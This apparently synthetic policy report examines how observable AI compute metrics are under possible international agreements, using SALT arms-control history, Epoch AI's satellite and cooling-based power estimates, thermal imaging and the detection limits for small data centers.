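# How observable AI compute metrics are, and how well they predict capability

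## What a compute agreement could count, and how a rival could check it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable models are trained in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and cost billions of dollars. These data centers are much harder to move than an algorithm, which can fit on a memory stick. Largely for that reason, several groups have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI by limiting compute, much as Cold War treaties restrained nuclear forces by limiting missiles.

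No compute agreement exists, and the United States and China, the two states it would need most, have only started talking. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported their first AI dialogue in September 2026, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a plan for a further round by November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no reported commitment specifies a quantity of compute to limit.

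### Five metrics and the formula that links them

The metric of an agreement is the quantity it limits. Negotiators could plausibly choose among five.

Chip count is the number of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. Total die area is the area of silicon in those chips, in square millimetres. Total memory is the amount of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside each accelerator and supplies data fast enough for AI work. All three measure stocks of hardware, so they change only when somebody makes, moves or scraps equipment.

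Power is a rate, measured in watts. An agreement would have to specify whether it means IT power, which covers only the computers, or facility power, which covers the whole site, including cooling. Training FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations) used to train one model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations performed per second.

Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that still serves as a yardstick, make a convenient example. Together they contain about 8 square metres of processor silicon, roughly the floor of a small bedroom, and 800 terabytes of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, put the power draw of such a cluster at about 10 megawatts. How much training it can do depends on its use:

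Training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform. It depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the 10,000 H100s run for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, they perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

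The formula also shows how an owner could increase compute while staying within each limit. Under a cap on chip count, an owner can still use faster chips, lower the precision, write better software to raise utilization, or run the training for longer. Caps on die area or memory prevent some of the gain from faster chips, because a chip with more silicon and more memory usually computes faster, but a newer manufacturing process gets more arithmetic out of the same area. Under a power cap, an owner can still improve efficiency. Counting in H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100 at a stated precision, avoids much of this problem, but whoever checks the total must then know how fast each chip is as well as how many there are.

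A cap on training FLOP closes all of these gaps because it applies to the product of the four terms. But two of those terms, utilization and time, depend on how people use the hardware, so a photograph of a building can't show them. An outsider can also estimate training FLOP without these terms, from a model's size and the amount of data its developer trained it on. A cap on hardware limits everything the owner might do with it, including serving models to customers, whereas a cap on training FLOP limits only training runs and lets the owner keep accumulating chips.

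### Ways of checking

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons between 1969 and 1979. National technical means (NTM) are a state's own tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence, for checking a treaty without access to the other state's sites. In Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the first SALT accord on offensive weapons, each party promised not to interfere with the other's NTM or use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. These promises did not require either party to change its existing construction practices.

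States can go further with cooperative measures, which make their own forces or sites easier to observe from a distance. Under SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft observable features showing that they could not serve as bombers. A data center operator might similarly let the other side install an electricity meter.

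On-site inspection means agreed visits by inspectors. Inspectors can tour a declared facility, one that the host state has reported under the agreement, on a regular schedule. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Someone has to find an undeclared facility before inspectors can ask to visit it.

These methods differ in what they require of the state being monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellites need no permission, drones and aircraft need access to airspace, and electricity records need a utility's cooperation. A government with something to hide can refuse overflights and pressure the utility.

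A metric's observability is how well an outside party can detect, measure and attribute it, given that party's access and the other side's wish to mislead them. In practice, assessing it means answering six questions.

1. Can the outsider detect the thing at all?
2. How large is the error in measuring it? An estimate good to within a factor of two will catch a tenfold violation and miss a 30 percent one.
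3. Whose is it? The owner of a chip, the operator of the building and the customer who rents the machine may be different companies in different countries.
4. Does the answer arrive in time? Chips take years to accumulate. A large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in days.
5. Does the reading survive deception? Koopmanschap and Barten rate each detection method twice, once for a facility that nobody is trying to hide and once for one under active concealment, and the ratings differ.
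6. How much access does all this take?

A metric can do well on some of these and badly on others. Nuclear missile silos did well on nearly all of them, which is why the first SALT agreement limited silos.

### Launchers and warheads

The 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, although warheads matter most in a nuclear exchange. Neither side would accept inspectors on its territory, but analysts could count silos and submarine launch tubes in satellite photographs. The agreement stopped both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the resulting totals as 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with ceilings of 710 and 950 launch tubes on submarines. Both sides also agreed not to enlarge their silos by more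 than 10 to 15 percent, which analysts could check from above. Article IV left them free to modernize the missiles inside.

They did so with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send several warheads to separate targets. Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) reproduces the Pentagon's estimates of strategic warheads, including the weapons on bombers. The estimates for mid-1972 were 5,700 American warheads and 2,500 Soviet ones, and those for January 1981 were 9,000 and 7,000. The Soviet total nearly tripled while both governments were negotiating ceilings on launchers. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces the growth in warheads on Soviet land-based missiles to MIRVs, which the 1972 agreement did not restrict and SALT II limited only moderately.

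This was arguably worse than a loophole, because a missile carrying ten warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos and is itself a tempting target, so both sides gain from shooting first. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, records the criticism that the agreements had for this reason intensified the arms race. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the negotiations, later conceded much of the point in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, saying that multiple warheads had been making the SALT approach obsolete.

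Officials at the time disagreed about which metric to limit. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973, wanted to limit throw weight, the payload a missile can lift, because the large Soviet missiles had room for many more warheads than they yet carried. According to the Department of Defense account, Kissinger and his staff preferred to base proposals on whatever Moscow might accept, such as limits on launcher numbers. Before Schlesinger arrived, his department had argued that even throw weight was secondary, and that only a limit on accuracy would keep American silos safe. But analysts could not judge accuracy from photographs of silos, because it depends on the missile's guidance system.

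Besides the limits of satellites, the United States had its own reasons to leave warheads uncounted. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States had tested deployable MIRVs by 1969, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and links the absence of any restriction to that lead. The higher Soviet launcher ceilings were partly compensation for American technology. An AI agreement would probably create the same temptation. A cap on chip count would favor a country with faster chips, so a country with slower ones would probably ask for a larger allowance.

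SALT II tried to fix the metric with counting rules that didn't require on-site inspection. If either side had ever tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. Each party could have at most 1,200 MIRVed ballistic missiles, with no more than 820 of them in land-based launchers. Each existing type of land-based missile could carry no more warheads than the most it had carried in a flight test, because the other side could observe flight tests. This gave an upper bound that was sometimes loose. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven reentry vehicles but was never deployed with more than three.

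Rivals still had to infer how many warheads each missile actually carried. In December 1980 the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the Soviet Union deployed about 8,500 strategic warheads, assuming the largest load known for each type of missile (Hansard 1980). Two weeks later the Pentagon put the number at 7,000. The two close allies' estimates differed by about 20 percent, even though both could count the launchers almost exactly.

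The United States never ratified SALT II, though it agreed to comply as long as Moscow did, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control*. START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to limit the total number of warheads. It let inspectors look at the front end of a selected missile to check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared for that type. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors checked the actual number on individual missiles. Moving from the easily checked metric to the one that mattered took nineteen years and a great deal of access.

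That access has since ended. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement.

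The parallel with compute is close. Chips correspond to launchers, and the peak speed of each chip to the number of warheads on each missile. Better algorithms, which let a developer get more capability from the same arithmetic, roughly correspond to accuracy. Compute is harder to verify in one respect, because training FLOP measures past activity and the chips look the same after a run as before it. An inspector who arrives a month late can still count warheads.

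### What recent proposals would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four concentrate on verification methods and set no threshold. The other four set thresholds: a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for an international "pause button", a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives these thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The conversions into H100s assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip at 16-bit precision.

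| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Speed prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | none | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

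(Post-training is further training that a developer gives a model after the main run.)

The strictest and loosest training limits differ by a factor of 1,000 and would pose very different problems for verifiers. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 in nearly eight years. To enforce the lower limit, a verifier would have to detect three days of training on a cluster that may spend the rest of the year on permitted work.

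Thresholds on hardware seem to address this problem by using a limit on something physical to help enforce a limit on something that is hard to see. The Scher proposal starts monitoring at 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach its training limit, so a cluster too small to be monitored is also too slow to break the rule by itself. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* works in a similar way, since a developer who stays under 10,000 H100s cannot reach 10^27 FLOP in any useful time. This protection weakens if a developer links several small clusters into one run or switches to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of the same chips. It also weakens as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fall, that thresholds will have to fall too, and that hidden facilities will become harder to find as they shrink.

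As Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate them, none of the four proposals sets a limit in die area, memory or megawatts. Their metrics are closer to the underlying concern, which is how much training a developer can do. Verifiers, however, would probably have to start with the cooling equipment on a roof or the current in a power line and work back to the chips.

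## Estimating a known data center's power from satellite images

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data center has to remove. At most large AI data centers, the cooling equipment sits on the roof or in rows beside the walls, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst who knows how much heat each unit can remove can roughly estimate how much power the computers inside could use. This method requires knowing the data center's location, and searching a whole country for unknown sites is a separate, harder problem.

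The most detailed public version comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its *Methodology* explains how the group estimates the power of each site in an open database of AI data centers.

### What an optical image shows

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free optical images at a resolution of 10 metres, meaning that each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres wide. A large data hall appears as a pale block a few dozen pixels long. Analysts can tell roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roof, but they can't make out individual cooling fans, since even a big one, 5.5 metres across, is smaller than a pixel.

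In a commercial image at 50 centimetres, the same fan is 11 pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats this resolution as the minimum for identifying the separate parts of a site, such as substations, rows of generators and cooling towers. Some cooling units have many small fans, typically less than a metre across, which blur together at resolutions coarser than about 30 centimetres. Epoch AI looks for images at least that sharp because it uses the number of fans in its calculation. A recent image of this quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which may be a problem for a researcher but not for a government.

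Epoch AI looks for three features together. External cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans, or dark holes, on top. Backup generators are also rectangular, but they have no fans. They stand in rows along the building, sometimes with an exhaust stack on each. In the United States, the substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually an open gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, a rectangular building often covers it, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat gives operators a reason to enclose them.

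Together these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which has loading bays and trucks around its edges. They are weaker evidence that the data center is for AI, because a large building of ordinary web servers also needs cooling, generators and a grid connection.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's cooling model has five steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over a coil full of refrigerant and has many small ones.
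2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of a unit. At the Stargate site that Oracle operates for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans.
3. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that relate capacity to these visible dimensions, with separate models for chillers and towers.
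4. Calculate the power of the computers: IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.
5. Calculate the power of the whole site: facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead in the fourth step corrects for heat that doesn't come from computers. The cooling plant also has to remove heat from power supplies and lights, so total cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and facility power.

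Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Companies normally report it as an average over a period; Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI needs the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, which it calls peak PUE. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better evidence, it assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

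Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is an ideal case for the third step. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these dimensions to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site allows a check, because it gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 4,396 watts:

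144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the convention assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) as it passes through the tower. If it cools less, the towers remove less heat from the same flow. So the check confirms that Epoch AI judged the size of the towers correctly, but judging how much computing they serve is harder.

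The fourth step works much less well at Omaha. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power in that one building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, or 237 MW for the three in operation. The cooling capacity is about 2.7 times that per-building figure, so an analyst who applied the formula mechanically would have badly overestimated the building's IT power. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days or for denser chips later on.

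### How large the errors are

Epoch AI compared its cooling model's predictions with other figures where it had them, some of which were themselves estimates, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips. The predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of these figures. The largest error was originally bigger, but Epoch AI reduced it by tuning the model partly on the same reference data. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites Epoch AI had already studied. Epoch AI had a true value for cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's predictions were very close in both.

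Epoch AI judges that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a more useful figure for a verifier. If an agreement capped each site at 100 MW of IT power and an analyst estimated a rival's site at 120 MW, the true value could easily be anywhere from 86 to 168 MW. The whole 80 percent range would be above the cap only if the estimate exceeded 140 MW, and the true value could still fall outside that range.

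The total power of many sites is easier to estimate than the power of one, at least in principle. If the errors at twenty similar sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the same 80 percent range for the sum would shrink to about 8 percent either way. But the sites might share some errors, because a country favors a type of cooling unit that Epoch AI's specifications cover badly, or because its operators all run their fans differently from what the model assumes. Judging by the manufacturers' specifications, differences in how fans are run could put real capacity anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

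Epoch AI has seen a larger error from misidentified equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW. Evaporation removes far more heat than dry air does, so fans that look similar can correspond to very different amounts of power. Epoch AI noticed that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing estimates with floor area may therefore be a useful check, though it would probably not catch an error of 50 percent.

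The standard buildings of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. Until then, an agreement would have trouble banning it. The 1972 Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment but allowed existing construction practices to continue. A similar clause would presumably forbid adding a roof over a cooling yard, but not a standard design whose fans were never visible.

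Epoch AI can often limit these errors by comparing sources. For Abilene, it collected six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. American permits help a great deal, because operators of diesel generators normally need air-quality approval and their applications often list each generator's capacity. But backup capacity is sometimes well below the site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest sites. Publication rules also vary widely between countries, so an analyst studying a secretive rival would have fewer ways to catch a mistake like the one at Fairwater.

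### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites, and the results suggest that the images are better for tracking construction than for measuring power.

At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows parts of the site still without foundations. On 22 August the metal framework was still approaching completion, and the eastern end of the building was bare. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. In 2024 it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, and in April 2025 it moved the first phase to December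 2026.

Satellite images of construction would expose a company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors or a state that understates it to hide a breach of an agreement. They would also give a verifier early warning, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A large cluster, once running, might need only a few days for a forbidden training run. Before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

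The study tested power estimates on Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI calculated a facility power of about 200 to 500 MW from the site's cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists considers this consistent with the published figure of 300 MW, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The published figure is also an imperfect benchmark because it is the grid supply that xAI had requested, and gas turbines on the site can add to it. The comparison was not fully independent either, because the study's author had helped annotate Epoch AI's satellite images.

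The study's estimate from the substations was more accurate. The local utility had labeled one substation as 150 MW on a satellite image, and the study inferred a similar capacity for another that looked about the same size. The utility's figures were 142 MW from the first and 150 MW planned from the second. This method works only if someone has already published the capacity of one of the substations.

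### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is difficult to determine chip type, chip count or power consumption from an image.

Optical satellite images cannot show which chips a data center contains, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, then calculates the number of chips from the estimated power. This can work well, but the information about chip type comes from sales estimates, and any error in the power estimate carries over into the chip count.

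The later work partly answers the objection as it applies to power. Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can estimate how much power a site could use, typically within a factor of 1.4. But a count of cooling units gives only a rough upper limit on how much power the site actually uses because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, an analyst can count cooling towers in an image but cannot tell how fast their fans are turning.

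Some of a data center's power may go to computing other than AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity served other kinds of computing. AI's share has probably risen since, but a power estimate for a cloud company's campus may still include many ordinary servers. The newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might distinguish them from ordinary servers, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily.

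### Heat as a sign of activity

Optical images cannot reliably show whether a finished data center is switched on, so Epoch AI usually has to guess from the state of the building. It dated the start of operations in Omaha's first building to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. Cars in the parking lot show that people are on site, but they may be construction workers.

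Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they might show a data center's chillers, transformers and roof heating up when computing begins. The American Landsat satellites have collected such images for decades, but at low resolution. The thermal instrument on Landsat 9 samples the ground every 100 metres, according to USGS's *Landsat 9 Thermal Instrument Completes Baseline Thermal Vac Test* (2019), so one pixel covers a hectare. Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a facility with 10,000 H100s at about 2,000 square metres, a fifth of that pixel, so the sensor would blend the facility's heat with that of the surrounding land.

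Landsat images are also infrequent. According to NASA, one satellite passes over a given place every 16 days, and two together pass over it every 8 days. A short training run could fit between two passes. A University of Wisconsin poster on energy companies' use of NASA data (Friedland, 2025) shows Landsat thermal imagery of the QTS Atlanta 1 data center and its surroundings from the first half of 2022, next to an ordinary photograph of the site. The poster illustrates what Landsat can offer but does not test it.

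SatVu, a London company, sells much sharper thermal images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish individual large cooling units. HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026), and SatVu released the first images from HotSat-3 in December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026).

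HotSat-2's images are hard to turn into temperatures because the satellite works in the mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that analysts measure the absolute temperature of the sea's surface by comparing two channels near 11 and 12 micrometres, because the difference between them reveals how much radiation water vapor has absorbed. HotSat-2 lacks such a pair, although Landsat 9 has one at 100-metre resolution. Buildings are also hard to measure because bare metal gives off less infrared than painted metal at the same temperature, and in daylight a mid-wave sensor picks up reflected sunlight. An analyst can therefore more safely compare a chiller with its neighbor, or with itself a month earlier, than estimate its absolute temperature.

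Even a perfect temperature measurement would not give the power directly. A cooling tower sheds much of its heat as water vapor, so it can remove many megawatts without getting very warm, while a dry cooler removing the same amount of heat may look much hotter.

Most of the evidence for what sharp thermal images can do comes from SatVu, the company that sells them. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (SatVu, 2026) claims that the company's images often show a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. SatVu's demonstration is a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes as a 700 MW facility. SatVu took the picture with its first satellite before the camera failed, as Payload reported. The company said that the pattern of heat shows which sections of the site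 are running (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

The claim is plausible, since idle transformers and chillers do cool down. But SatVu's article includes no power estimate or error rate, and its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is too strong, because thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between such images and a data center's metered load. Epoch AI, which uses thermal imagery but doesn't sell it, offers some support. It sometimes relies on thermal video from drones to judge whether a site is operating and what type of cooling it has, but drones fly far closer than satellites and need access to the airspace. For now, a sharp thermal image seems reliable enough to show that part of a site is running, but not whether the site is running at 50 or 90 percent of capacity.

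### Installed capacity and actual draw

Satellite images provide evidence mainly about a data center's capacity, which is higher than its average consumption. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at the sites in its database is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A data center with 100 MW of IT capacity and a peak PUE of 1.2 has a facility capacity of 120 MW, and on these figures would draw 72 to 96 MW on average. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also defines capacity as the most power that a facility's electrical equipment can deliver, and treats the average share in use over a year as a separate number.

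An agreement that relied on satellites would therefore do better to limit installed capacity than electricity consumed. SALT II dealt with a similar problem by counting every launcher of a type as MIRVed once its owner had tested that type with a MIRVed missile, whatever each launcher actually held. Negotiators could likewise assume that every data center has as much computing capacity as its visible cooling could support. That would give an upper bound as long as no cooling was hidden, though sometimes a loose one. Google's building in Omaha, for example, would count for more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI thinks it has, which would give Google good reason to let inspectors read its electricity meter.

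## How small a data center can be and still be found

Epoch AI could measure the fans at Google's Omaha site because it already knew where the site was. Finding undeclared data centers across a country is harder, because an analyst has to notice a building among thousands or millions of others before measuring it. Missing a site also does much more damage than an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.4.

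### What the public search has found

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, another database or a social media post, and then uses satellite images to find the exact spot. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch seldom discovers a data center by scanning the ground, but it has found some by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, its analysts came across new AWS and Microsoft sites.

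None of these companies was trying to hide. A verifier looking for an undeclared site might not know which province to search or what the building should look like.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The worldwide total comes from its separate estimates of chip sales, so a mistake in either database would shift the percentage. In late November the database held 99 sites, mostly in the United States, and Epoch AI estimated their combined IT power at 15.7 GW.

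A much lower figure, 15 percent, still circulates. It dates from November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted it correctly. The database was new then and covered 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten repeated the figure in July 2026, when it was probably well out of date, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent for mid-September.

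Epoch AI mostly picks sites by size, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing, so neither percentage is a detection rate. The missing half is therefore largely capacity that a small research group has not yet catalogued, and a government with its own satellites could presumably find much more of it. But the database also provides little evidence of how well the same methods would work if an owner published nothing.

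### Coverage in China

Coverage is much thinner in China. *The Build-out*, Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data from September 2026, includes 86 sites, only three of them in China. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of how much China is building.

Two of the Chinese entries are in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents for a Huawei campus, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 for a campus operated by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 32,000 for a site in Hebei province. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 1.12 million AI chips for all of China. If that figure is also in H100-equivalents, these three sites hold about a fifth of the total, though the comparison is rough because the estimates are from different dates.

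There are many places to check. China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, plus 60 "intelligent computing centers", according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense institute. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, an older database, lists Chinese clusters only in anonymized form, so researchers may also know more than they publish.

Observers can find a data center without knowing who owns the chips in it. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* changed the owner of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab from VNET to ByteDance and labeled the new attribution "speculative". An agreement that gave each company its own compute allowance would need firmer evidence of ownership.

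### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well each detection method works for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. Satellite detection depends mainly on cooling equipment, because little else about the outside of a data center distinguishes it from other buildings.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 MW or more, which is in the same class as Bayin Ulanqab. Its cooling plant is easy to spot unless someone has disguised it.

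A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and normally uses large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this with an American survey of commercial buildings, in which 43 percent of buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of the rest. Since 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, a row of towers would look odd beside a building that size.

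This argument assumes that the owner puts the chips in a building of about the right size. The same towers would not stand out next to a large factory. The argument also doesn't hold for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them too. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of the almost six million commercial buildings in America, but that still leaves an analyst with well over 100,000 candidates. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have units of that kind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images of a site this small would show nothing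 distinctive. Drone images are sharper but show the same exterior.

Looking for smaller data centers also increases the number of real ones to check. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide were larger than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were larger than 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. A large intelligence agency could plausibly study a thousand sites one at a time, but it would struggle to do so with 30,000, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

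### The evidence for a 10 MW floor

The claim that satellite images can be used to identify data centers down to about 10 MW rests largely on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to distinguish data centers from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest is listed in the data as a small university cluster.

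Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could spot half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are as consistent with a detection floor of 4 MW as with one of 10 MW. A better classifier, or a person carefully examining sharper images, might find even smaller data centers.

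The test could also overstate how well the program finds data centers. Clymer had to use data centers that somebody had already identified, which leaves out any that an owner had kept hidden. A perfect score on real data centers also doesn't measure how many other buildings the program would flag. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms, each needing a closer look.

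Koopmanschap and Barten concede most of this. They treat Clymer's result as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, and they note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. It seems fair to use 10 MW as a working figure, but not as a physical limit.

### What a site at the floor could train

Whether that floor is low enough depends on what the agreement forbids. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. The time they would need to reach a training limit is the limit divided by that speed. The other rows of the table scale in proportion.

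| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
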